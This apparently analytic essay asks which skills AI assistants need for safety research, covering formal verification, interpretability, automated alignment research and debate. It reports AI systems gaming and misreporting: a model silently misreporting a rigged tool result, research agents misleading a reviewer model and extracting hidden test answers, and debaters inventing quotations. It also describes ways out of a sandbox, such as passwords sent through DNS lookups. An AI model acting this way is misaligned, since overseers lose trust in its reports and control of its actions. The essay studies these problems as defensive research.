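The theorem is about polynomials in variables that are each 0 or 1, where the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the change in the value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The theorem guarantees that if the value of a degree-d polynomial varies by a fixed amount, some variable has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶, however many variables there are.

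This lets an ordinary computer imitate a quantum one. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind with degree at most 2T. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. The number of reads grows only as a fixed power of T. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

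Formal checking didn't prevent people from misreading the result. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson explains that the theorem rules out one kind of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows a gap between a paper and its formal proof. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. ETH says that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for this needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026 internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's model found the core algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both papers give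 a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Divided by n, the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any c.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)² in place of log log n. This bound is slightly weaker but still refutes ETH. Szeider read the formal statement and, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found it correct for the weaker bound. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers described an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, published machine checks connecting the two in early November. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, because no proof checker can do that.

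A reader could also overestimate the theorem's practical value. ETH is false, but OpenAI's algorithm doesn't solve real scheduling problems any faster. Szeider calculated that it tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The word "verified" on its own proves even less. A Lean package called *p_ne_np* is described as a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite. They can't both be right, and the question is still open. *p_ne_np* relies on two axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, and an axiom can assume everything that is hard to prove.

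Persuasion skill becomes useful again at the specification, because an assistant that wanted to mislead people could prove a weak statement and describe it as a strong one. The defence is to keep the specification short, since people must read it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that readers of another release of AI-produced mathematics can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. They still have to understand those twelve statements, and it is safer to ask for an explanation from an assistant with little persuasion skill.

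Unrestricted models produced both of these results, so neither shows that a restricted assistant could have done the same. But the proofs don't require hacking, manipulation or outplanning an opponent. If restricting a model made it less likely to find them, the cause would probably be damage to its general reasoning.

### A learning algorithm and a sandbox

Suppose a researcher wants to prove that a learning algorithm settles down. Gradient descent, the basis of most AI training, repeatedly moves a model's weights x in the direction that lowers the error f(x) fastest. Assume that the slope ∇f never changes faster than some rate L. Then for any two settings x and y,

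f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)|y − x|²

One step of gradient descent, with step size 1/L, goes from x to y = x − ∇f(x)/L. Substituting this gives

f(y) ≤ f(x) − |∇f(x)|²/(2L)

so each step lowers the error by at least |∇f(x)|²/(2L). The error can't go below some minimum f*, which limits the total of these reductions. After T steps from a starting point x₀, the smallest squared slope so far is therefore at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it reaches places that are as flat as anyone likes.

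A restricted assistant could do all of this. Somebody still has to notice what the theorem leaves out. A flat place may have a high error, real networks may not satisfy the assumption about L, and the theorem doesn't cover how the trained model behaves towards people. It also takes mathematical care to spot a mistake that makes the assumptions contradict each other, because the checker would still accept the theorem even though it would apply to nothing.

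Suppose the researcher wants to prove that a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running an untrusted AI agent, blocks outside connections. An obvious specification is that no program inside ever has an open connection to a machine outside. The researcher could prove this by induction, showing that the sandbox starts with no such connection and that no permitted operation creates one.

But an agent could still get data out. If the sandbox allows it to look up domain names, it can look up a made-up name containing a password, and whoever runs that domain's server can read it. It can also write the password to a file that a program outside the sandbox uploads every night. To rule out these leaks, the researcher has to state in the specification what the attacker can do, including which operations it can call, which other programs it can influence and whether it can talk to staff. This takes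 skill at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, and the researcher would normally start from a threat modeller's list of attacks.

Formal verification reduces the need for strategic skill because the specification covers every program the agent could run, so nobody has to guess which one it would choose. But a capable agent would look for moves that the specification omits, and anticipating those does take strategic skill. Persuasion also matters if the agent can talk to a guard, because nobody has a mathematical model of a guard good enough to prove that the agent couldn't persuade her to open the door.

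The ratings in this table are judgements based on the two examples, not measurements.

| Step | Learning theorem | Sandbox proof |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the property | None | Finding flaws, some strategy |
| Write the specification | None | Finding flaws, some strategy |
| Model the system | None | Finding flaws |
| Search for a proof | None | Some finding of flaws |
| Check it by machine | None | None |
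| Judge the specification | A little persuasion, to explain it | Finding flaws, strategy, a little persuasion |

### Proofs about real software

Formal verification used to take years of expert effort, which ruled it out for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project also used in one of the exploitation tests in the previous section.

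Each proof shows that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Software converted the projects' existing fuzz tests into specifications, so nobody had to choose a property for each library. OpenNET's Russian report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines for a checker called Rocq. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard.

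Along the way Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Finding bugs is hard to avoid in this work, because a flawed program can't be proved free of flaws, and the failed proof helps locate the flaw. A restricted assistant that can't find flaws would therefore do the work badly. Filters like those on Opus 5, which block searches for flaws in compiled code, could also interfere. An assistant that can find flaws but can't exploit them would be much better suited to the work.

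A proof also doesn't cover anything its model omits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that frontier models produced with expert guidance, covering a whole compiled program on the x86 processors common in ordinary computers. Working on the compiled file removes the need to trust the compiler, but the model of the processor and operating system still has to be right.

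Other bugs violate no written rule. An online bank's program can let any customer read any other customer's statements and still run without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that the bank's program has no such bug, somebody first has to write down who may read what. Accordingly, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) finds that the bottleneck moves to specifications and models as proofs become easier to produce.

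### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI itself. Their programme has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The British research agency ARIA funded work along these lines under Dalrymple's direction.

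Anthropic's software proofs have the same three parts on a small scale. The model of Linux and the processor is the world model, "exits normally" is the safety specification, and Rocq checks the proofs. AI has greatly reduced the work needed for the third part since 2024. Nobody has done anything comparable for a general AI acting in the world.

Critics object that nobody can write the specification. People disagree about what counts as harm, and even an agreed definition would have to be translated into the terms of a physical model. An AI that talks to people also affects the world by changing what they believe and do, so the world model would have to represent persuasion and the responses of other agents. The full programme therefore depends heavily, in its subject matter, on the skills that a restricted assistant lacks, although checking its proofs requires none of them.

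Supporters reply that developers don't have to define safety in general. They could have a general AI design a controller for a power grid, along with a proof that it keeps the voltage within set limits, and then install only the controller. This is a good answer where engineers already know the limits. But the AI that designed the controller would still have to stay in something like the sandbox above, and the proof about that sandbox depends on somebody having thought of what the AI might try.

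## Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain why a trained model behaves as it does by studying the numbers inside the network. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as a language or a rhyme, and for circuits, the connections through which features affect each other and the model's output. By contrast, a proof about a sandbox covers any program that runs inside it but doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does.

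Mechanistic interpretability is nearly all computing and statistics, so researchers need little persuasion, cyber or strategic skill to do it. They have more need to understand these skills as subjects of study. For example, a researcher who finds the pattern behind a model's manipulative answers has to recognise manipulation, and an AI assistant that understands manipulation poorly may give the pattern a harmless name.

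### From activations to a safety finding

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a single meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation h as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction that belongs to one feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training keeps nearly all the a's at zero, so only a few features are active at once.

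An assistant runs the model on many texts and stores the activations. It then gathers the texts on which one feature is most active and proposes a label for that feature. To test the label, it intervenes, for example by adding a multiple of d to h while the model writes, and measures whether the output changes as the label predicts. Finally, someone decides what the finding implies about the model's safety.

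That last decision can be the hardest part. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly features affect a particular output, showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A feature for "ends in 91" then outweighed one for "ends in 92".

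The circuit was fairly clear, but it was less clear whether the model was being deceptive. The researchers found signs of deception in the activations, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. They concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Drawing that distinction requires an understanding of deception, but not skill at deceiving.

### Flattery and false promises

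A company's chatbot might have one feature that activates when it flatters customers and another that activates when it makes promises it can't keep. An assistant would have to label both.

The texts that most activate the flattery feature are full of praise, which suggests the label "compliments", but the feature might respond only to undeserved praise. To test this, the assistant could attach the same enthusiastic comment to a good poem and to a dreadful one. If the feature activates only with the dreadful poem, "praise the user hasn't earned" is a better label.

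The other feature is harder to label, because a deceptive promise can match a sincere one word for word. "Your refund will arrive by Friday" is honest if the company gives refunds, and deceptive if the chatbot's instructions include a no-refund policy. An assistant that reads only the sentence might label the feature "delivery dates". To find a better label, it has to think of checking what information the chatbot had.

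An assistant that mistakes a deception feature for one about dates could correct the mistake with an intervention, but only if it counts true and false promises separately. If it weakened the feature and repeated a hundred conversations, and false promises fell from 40 to 5 while true ones stayed at 50, that would be good evidence that the feature represents deception. But an assistant that believed the feature was about dates would probably count dates instead.

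Mislabelling matters because there are far too many features for people to examine each one. A safety team that searches the labels for "deception" will miss a deception feature mislabelled "delivery dates".

The table rates each step for features like these two. The ratings are judgements based on the example, not measurements. For a feature that tracks rhymes, every entry would be "none".

| Step | Tool dependence | Subject dependence |
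|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | None | Low, to choose texts that include manipulation |
| Propose a label | None | High |
| Intervene | None | None |
| Measure the effect | Low, to write test sentences | Medium |
| Judge what it means for safety | None | High |

Writing the test sentences takes much less persuasion skill than simulating the users who argue for ten turns in the first section's flattery study, but a badly designed filter might still block the sentences.

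### Whether an explainer's knowledge limits its labels

Automatic labels have gone wrong in roughly this way. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but that an existing system had labelled as third-person singular verbs. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature for having something "under one's belt" whose label was just "belt". Sentences that a model wrote from that label didn't activate the feature strongly.

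Puri and colleagues also compared models at a related task, rating how clearly a text expresses a given concept. When GPT-4o found the concept clearly present, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed 70 per cent of the time and a 70-billion-parameter one agreed 93 per cent of the time. Better models are therefore better judges of labels, but the larger model is better at most things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject knowledge.

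There is also evidence on the other side. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that a label's score in one test depended far more on which texts were sampled than on which model wrote the label. In that test, a model uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean that changing the labelling model or the texts made no difference. The share was 0.75 for one network and 0.85 for another when they changed the model that wrote the labels, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew a new random sample of texts. However, they compared only two labelling models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and neither was a restricted assistant.

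*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that autoencoder features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while models were plainly lying in a game. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. The others may respond to text about deception rather than to the act of deceiving, a distinction the labels blurred. Alternatively, the autoencoder may never have isolated a feature for lying.

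Researchers can avoid labelling features by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations from known lies and truths. Somebody still has to decide which training examples are lies, so this method also depends on knowledge of the subject, but at an earlier step. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes were not clearly better at detecting deception when they used autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

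### Translating activations into text

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly. One such model, called an activation oracle, is trained to answer questions about them such as "What is the assistant's tone?" (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). In a related method called LatentQA, another language model writes the prompts that produce the activations, as well as the questions and answers about them (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If a restricted assistant wrote that material, it might include few good questions about manipulation, and the resulting oracle would get little practice at detecting manipulation.

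The closest thing to a test of the mislabelling problem uses a word game. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the small model Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the copies' activations, expecting each oracle to specialise in its own copy's secret. On copies trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35 per cent.

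A probe could still recover the secret word from inside the failing oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers made the right answer more likely again. The oracle had the information but had learned not to report it, and it was often confident in a wrong word. If developers train a restricted assistant to avoid talking about manipulation, it could similarly fail to report manipulation, even if it still understands the subject. This is an extrapolation from one small model and five secret words.

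Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a different method, the natural language autoencoder, which needs no question-and-answer data. One copy of the model being studied turns an activation h into a short text, and a second, shortened copy turns the text back into an activation ĥ. They train the pair to make |h − ĥ|² small, so the text has to carry information about h. The autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

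Text descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model doesn't say. In a safety test where Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, it declined and never mentioned suspecting a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across 16 evaluations, the method detected unusual levels of such suspicion in 10, and in 7 of those the model never voiced it. Someone has to distinguish a model that suspects a test from one that is merely processing text that looks like an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to build an automatic grader for this, though the final version agreed with them on 97 per cent of 186 hand-graded descriptions. This work has a subject dependence on strategic skill.

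The descriptions also contain many false details. They are more reliable about a text's general theme than about specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that descriptions can also be too vague, as when a sentence about a particular film award in 2002 becomes "an award ceremony was held". Vagueness is probably the bigger danger with manipulation, because "a friendly reply" could be a true description of flattery. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that the confidence score an oracle gives when asked was not informative, though agreement among twenty of its answers was.

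### Agents that audit models

An auditing agent carries out a whole audit itself, choosing its tools and forming its own theories about what is wrong with a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only talk to the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to generate varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

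Interpretability tools helped less, and mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. One of these models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. An activation oracle raised that to 14, but two tools that don't use the model's internals reached 15. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, interpretability tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

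Agents often had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They made this mistake even though their persuasion skill hadn't been removed. They could just as easily miss things that had nothing to do with persuasion. Given features about the input and output formats of programming problems, they failed to work out that a model was faking solutions by hard-coding the expected answers. Both failures look like a general weakness at forming hypotheses, which removing persuasion skill might not affect.

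Natural language autoencoders did better in a separate audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The audited model secretly pursued whatever it believed its training would reward, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common.

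### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

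Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Pre-release audits have also missed serious problems. In its assessment of recent incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of misalignment that severe.

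This change probably increases the agenda's subject dependence. A team trying to explain a whole network can spend years on features for rhymes and arithmetic, but a team investigating why a model broke into a computer or tried to cover up its actions has to follow the attack and work out what the model predicted its overseers would notice. An assistant with knowledge of these subjects could help even if it can't carry out an attack, but one whose developers had filtered them out of its training data would be much less useful.

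### Whether a less persuasive auditor is a better one

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits suggests that limiting an explainer's persuasion skill has an advantage, because the explainer is then less able to persuade people to accept a wrong label. In an invented example, a restricted and an unrestricted explainer each label the same 100 features that carry manipulation, and reviewers accept nine in ten of the correct labels from either one. The restricted explainer labels 60 correctly, and reviewers accept one in ten of its wrong labels, so they end up with 54 correct labels and 4 wrong ones. The unrestricted explainer labels 80 correctly but can persuade reviewers to accept eight in ten of its wrong labels, so they end up with 72 correct and 16 wrong. A team looking for any sign of manipulation would want the 18 extra correct labels, but a team about to certify a model as safe might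 worry more about the 12 extra wrong ones.

Reviewers can test an explainer's label without relying on its arguments, by checking whether the label predicts which new texts activate the feature and whether an intervention has the expected effect. Persuasion skill is more dangerous in the final report, where somebody argues that a set of findings means the model is safe. Training can also reduce the risk without removing any knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the descriptions their method produces may be honest even when the model being studied wouldn't be, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and not a reader's approval.

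To measure both effects, researchers could train two explainers that differ only in how much they learned about persuasion, and have both describe activations from AuditBench models. Some of these models would flatter users or try to make them emotionally attached, and others would have unrelated faults such as hard-coding test answers. The explainers would see only activations, because ordinary conversation already exposes the flattery. If the explainer that learned less about persuasion did worse on the manipulative models but equally well on the others, that would show that the gap in its knowledge makes its labels worse. The researchers would then tell both explainers to defend false labels to human reviewers, and count how many the reviewers accepted.

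If both effects turn out to be large, a laboratory could use an unrestricted model to propose the labels, automatic tests to discard the bad ones, and a restricted assistant to write the report.

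## Alignment training experiments and oversight by debate

Once an audit has found that a model flatters people or lies to them, researchers have to train it to stop. They change the training, measure the behaviour with tests fixed in advance, and try again. Research on debate follows much the same cycle, but it depends far more on persuasion skill because the models earn their score by persuading a judge.

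### Training against a measured failure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI carry out the whole research cycle in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealed uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is scored), giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training) and obeying prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model is processing). For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

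Four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a copy read the survey and the other copies' results, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another model checked the code against the paper and the rules. The copy then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator, which returned scores without revealing the test questions. Finally, the copy shared its result with the others.

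On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so a method has to improve on all of them to score well. For example, a method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 per cent on another scores √(0.80 × 0.05), or 20 per cent, whereas the ordinary average would be 42.5 per cent. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

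For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the assistants never saw. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to draw bad behaviour out of another. The trained models did better on almost every failure. For deception, however, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap on its benchmarks but lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to 5.7, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10.

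For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The assistants' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the assistants because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The assistants' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. The assistants didn't seem to need human guidance, since they did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own.

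In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model's score to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72 per cent.

All this works only for failures that somebody can measure. The assistants have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, as with new kinds of misbehaviour or errors that human reviewers can't see. It also works badly when a failure is measured in only one way. When a team of assistants optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it, but the same model closed only 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark and got worse on a third (−11.9 per cent). The checks also missed some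 damage. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for the evaluator to reject a drop of that size.

An earlier experiment, announced that April in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), set a more abstract problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising smarter AI. The measure was the "performance gap recovered":

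PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent with true labels. A student that reaches 75 per cent without them has recovered three quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The assistants reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise.

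### Where the skills enter the training loop

Training a model to resist manipulation usually means showing it some, so a restricted assistant working on failures such as deception and jailbreaks may have to write manipulative and attacking examples. The ones that the assistants wrote were crude and took very little persuasion skill. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues collected, 94 per cent used data made by templates or simple programs, and 41 per cent added adversarial wrappers such as injected instructions or jailbreak suffixes. One example of pressure in the paper for the best deception method is "I'll tip you $200 to tell me what I want to hear". The method made its false claims by taking a list of facts, such as capital cities, and shifting the answers along by a few places.

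The answers that the target model learned to imitate came from the target model itself or from a fixed rule, never from the assistants. Some methods also need bad answers for contrast. In one sycophancy method, the target model wrote these too, after being instructed to give in to the user. Chen and colleagues had forbidden the assistants to write subtle training answers so that any gain would come from the method and not from copying a stronger model. The ban also means that these results didn't depend on the assistants' skill at writing manipulative text.

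Building the tests takes more skill, and other people had already done it. The jailbreak benchmarks include attacks from earlier research projects, and Petri's auditor has to invent new ways to disguise harmful requests. A restricted assistant would probably be bad at building such tests and at adversarial testing of safeguards. The ratings below are judgements based on the published loop, not measurements.

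| Step | Persuasion | Cyber | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the literature, pick a method | Low, as a subject | None | None |
| Write the training data | Low | Low, for prompt injections | None |
| Describe the method, pass the code check | None | None | None |
| Train and score the model | None | None | None |
| Build the benchmarks and audits | High for some failures | Medium, for prompt injections | Medium, if the model can spot a test |

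There is some direct evidence that a lack of cyber skill doesn't hinder alignment research. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which did the research that Chen and colleagues report, do badly on ExploitBench. But both kept their persuasion and strategic skills, so nobody has tested the research loop with an assistant restricted in all three skills.

The assistants sometimes used such skills to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an assistant resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, which takes no special skill. But in eight, an assistant tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. One planned to copy a benchmark's format and defend this as "a generic pressure pattern". Making an assistant less persuasive would make it worse at this kind of deception without harming its ability to do honest research.

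Removing advanced cyber skill might not help as much. In the weak-to-strong experiment, assistants extracted hidden test answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They did this only for the five questions they were least sure of. Opus 4.6 found and exploited this weakness even though it could hardly ever write a browser exploit. None of the experimenters had predicted that. An assistant without advanced cyber skill would still need a scoring system that it can't easily game.

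### Debate and why it needs persuasion

Many research questions, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, have no benchmark. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train models on such questions. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and then a human decides which gave the more true and useful information.

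Suppose one debater claims that an experiment shows a new training method works. The other replies that the two groups of models had different learning rates, and points to the line of code that shows this. The judge might never have found that line among ten thousand, but can check it in a minute. If the first debater answers that the difference is too small to matter, the debate narrows to that question, which the judge may be able to settle.

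Training rewards each debater for winning over the judge. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to the model that proposed an answer, the proposer's reward is r and its critic's is 1 − r. Training therefore makes the models more persuasive, by whatever means work. Debate's supporters hope that when an able opponent can reply, the easiest way to persuade the judge is to be right. A debater also needs some strategic skill to anticipate what the opponent will say next, but it doesn't need cyber skill.

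*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested oversight by debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and each debater had to defend the one it was given. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single model that argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time.

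| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to win the judge over. They rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability

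1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. More persuasive debaters led AI judges to more right answers, because extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants led them to fewer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar benefit when models trained against copies of themselves.

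But in both studies, the debaters could quote passages from a story that the judge couldn't read. In Khan and colleagues' version, software marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater couldn't pass off an invented one. Real research disputes often depend on reasoning, which software can't verify in this way.

### Newer results for and against

Google DeepMind has since tested debate as a training method on mathematics problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its answers were correct. Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake remarks from the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's reward kept rising while the answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without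 one, and more importantly it stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

The critic didn't become honest, though. In early runs it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and wrote in capitals, and the judge often believed it. Allowing a reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, and warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to spot on subjects without a clear right answer.

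Debate can help human judges too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser didn't help. But 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing, so a model trained on such verdicts would often be rewarded for being wrong. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be chance.

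In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of one side arguing unfairly in debates about detective stories. They rewrote that side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. Across 369 human judges, this shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it had the right culprit. The figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because they kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also did not test debates in which both sides used these tricks, where the effects might cancel out.

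The advantage of arguing for the truth may also shrink as models improve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that truth helped human persuaders more than AI ones, perhaps because the AI was more persuasive in general. It studied conversations, so the finding may apply more to consultancy than to debate. If it also holds for debate, the benefit Khan and colleagues found from greater persuasiveness could end at some level of skill.

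### Using a separate debater

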